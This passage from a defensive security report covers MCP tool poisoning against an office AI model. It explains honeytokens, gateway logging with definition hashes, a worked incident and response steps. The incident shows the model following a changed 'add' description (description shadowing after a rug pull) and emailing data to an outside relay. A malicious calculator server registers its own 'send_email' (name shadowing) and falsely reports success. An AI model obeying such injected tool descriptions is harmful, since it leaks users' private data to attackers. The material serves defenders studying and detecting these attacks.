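A company can also plant a fake secret, known as a honeytoken, and watch for it being sent outside the company. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising the idea and lists four kinds: fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send one to an outsider, so an alarm is strong evidence that something is wrong.

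For the office assistant, the company could put a fake password in a folder that `read_file` can open. The gateway would search the arguments of every outgoing call for that password. It should raise the alarm when it finds the password in a call, rather than when the file is read, because an employee might innocently ask for a summary of the whole folder.

Some planted files alert a monitoring server when someone opens them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) notes that this fails if the thief is offline or a service removes the file's active content, which is common when people feed documents to language models. Searching at the gateway avoids that problem, but a simple search will miss a password that the model has encoded or split up.

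*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a design that keeps the real credentials in the software that runs the tools and shows the model only fake ones. If a hostile description causes the model to reveal a password, the attacker gets a fake. The paper does not cover credentials that leave in tool-call arguments, the main route in the attacks described here, so a company using this design would still need the search at the gateway.

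Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this kind of monitoring for deployed agents. It can't be the only alarm, because in most of their successful test attacks the planted secret never reached the decoy server. A description that diverts Dana's email would not trigger the alarm either, because the email contains no planted secret.

### What the log should contain

The Model Context Protocol leaves most logging decisions to developers. Its November 2025 specification only recommends that clients log tool usage for auditing. The NSA reports that many products keep no logs or record very little.

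A tool's displayed name is not enough to identify it, since two providers can use the same name. Shaikh and Montaruli found that several agent frameworks replaced tool names with hashes in transcripts, so they had to use the malicious server's own log to avoid undercounting attacks. They had access to that log because they ran the server. In a real attack, the log would belong to the attacker, so the company needs its own record at the gateway.

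A useful entry for one email might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-02T10:02:11Z",
  "session": "s-4471",
  "requested_by": "k.osei",
  "server_id": "company-mail",
  "server_address": "https://mail.example.com/mcp",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "definition_hash": "sha256:7c1e...",
  "code_version": "3.2.0",
  "other_definitions": { "calculator/add": "sha256:e95d..." },
  "arguments": {
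    "to": "relay@example.net",
    "body": "March total: 4,310"
  },
  "result": "Message sent",
  "approver": "automatic"
}
```

The server identifier should be the one the operator assigned. For a local server, the company can add a hash of the installed code to the version number. For a remote server, the version is only the provider's claim, and the log should mark it as such.

The `other_definitions` field is included because of description shadowing, where the hostile tool may never be called and so would not appear in a log of calls alone. Recording the hash of every definition in the session shows which descriptions could have influenced the email. The company also has to keep the full text behind each hash so the auditor can read it.

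Full arguments and results can contain private messages, so the company should limit who can read the log and mask any real passwords. It should also store the log where the assistant's tools can't change it.

### One incident in two logs

Dana complains on 3 December that only one of three expected messages arrived. The company's gateway had been set to warn about changed definitions without blocking them, and nobody had read the warnings. A basic log shows this:

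```text
1 Dec 09:14   send_email   success
2 Dec 10:02   send_email   success
2 Dec 15:37   send_email   success
```

All three calls look normal. An investigator might suspect a spam filter, or might suspect Dana of deleting the messages. The fuller log tells a different story:

| | 1 Dec 09:14 | 2 Dec 10:02 | 2 Dec 15:37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | `company-mail` | `company-mail` | `calculator` |
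| Hash of `send_email` | `7c1e` | `7c1e` | `51fa` |
| Hash of `add` in the session | `a40b` | `e95d` | `e95d` |
| Code version | 3.2.0 | 3.2.0 | 2.1.0 |
| Recipient | `dana@example.com` | `relay@example.net` | `dana@example.com` |
| Result | Message sent | Message sent | Message sent |
| Approver | K. Osei | Automatic | K. Osei |

On 2 December at 10:02, the genuine mail server sent the message to a stranger. This is description shadowing after a rug pull, because the definition of `add` had changed since the previous day and the saved text contains directions for using the mail tool.

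At 15:37, K. Osei approved the `send_email` call with the correct recipient, but the call went to the calculator server, which had added its own `send_email`. This was name shadowing, and the server's reply of "Message sent" was false. If the approval prompt showed only the tool's name and the recipient, K. Osei could not have noticed that the call was going to the wrong server.

The hash of `add` also limits the search, because the investigator can concentrate on sessions that loaded the changed definition. Without it, the company would have to suspect every email since it installed the calculator, or 12,000 messages at 200 a day over 60 working days.

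### Responding to the incident

1. **Disconnect the server.** Save its current definitions and a copy of any installed code as evidence, then block it at the gateway for every employee. End all sessions that loaded its tools, because their text may remain in the conversation.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Cancel every password and access token that the server held or could have received. According to the NSA, MCP servers rely on bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, and the protocol does not specify how to revoke them. The company therefore has to cancel each one with the service that issued it.
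3. **Find the affected calls.** Search for the server's identifier and for the hashes of its changed definitions. Include calls to other tools in the same sessions, since the description of `add` could also have influenced `read_file`. Then tell the people whose data left the company.
4. **Approve the tools again.** Treat the calculator as a new server, and review its definitions and code from the beginning. Before reconnecting it, change the gateway's setting so that it blocks altered definitions, and add the provider and recipient checks that would have stopped these two calls.

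### Where current defences are thin

Rostamzadeh and colleagues sorted their 49 attacks by the layer that should stop each one, then judged which of 13 defence products and research systems could detect, block or limit them. They did not run the attacks, so their percentages show what each defence is designed to cover, not whether it works.

| Layer | Highest coverage by one defence | Defences with any coverage |
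|---|---:|---:|
| Model | 44% | 8 of 13 |
| Host application | 38% | 10 of 13 |
| Client software | 36% | 8 of 13 |
| Server and tool execution | 50% | 10 of 13 |
| Network connection | 50% | 3 of 13 |
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | 9 of 13 |

The network layer, where attackers can intercept and alter messages between a client and a server, has the fewest defences. Coverage of the host application is also weak, although the user's request, the available tools and the planned call are most visible there. Only two of the 13 defences, MindGuard and AIM-Guard-MCP, target how the model reaches its decision.

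The exact percentages are unreliable. The summary table lists the gateway ToolHive as covering 100% of registry attacks, but the paper's attack-by-attack table shows it covering none. MindGuard is listed at 50% in the summary, but the detailed table shows it covering only one of the six registry attacks. The shortage of network defences is more believable because it appears in both tables.

The NSA (2026) published its guidance on MCP on 20 May 2026, and several of its requests address these weak layers.

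| What the NSA asks of operators | Example for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Filter outgoing connections | Let the mail server contact only the mail service |
| Validate parameters | Reject missing, oversized or unexpected values |
| Sandbox tools | Give the calculator no access to files |
| Sign messages and give them an expiry time | Stop an attacker from altering a call or sending it again later |
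| Treat every tool's output as untrusted | Inspect the calculator's result before the model reads it |
| Keep an inventory with versions and patch history | Find every copy of a vulnerable server quickly |
| Scan the network for MCP servers | Find servers that nobody approved |

The NSA asks operators to log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, plus hashes of the results where feasible. It also asks them to feed these logs into the company's existing security monitoring so staff can spot unexpected calls. This would have revealed both the wrong recipient and the wrong server in Dana's case. The guidance doesn't include hashes of tool definitions, which the investigator needed to connect the diverted email to `add`.

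The NSA's advice on signed messages will be difficult for a company to follow alone, because MCP has no built-in signatures and both the client and the server would need to support an extension. Filtering connections and keeping better logs are easier first steps. The NSA also warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still limited and immature, so a company that relies on a gateway for these checks should test it with harmless versions of the attacks.
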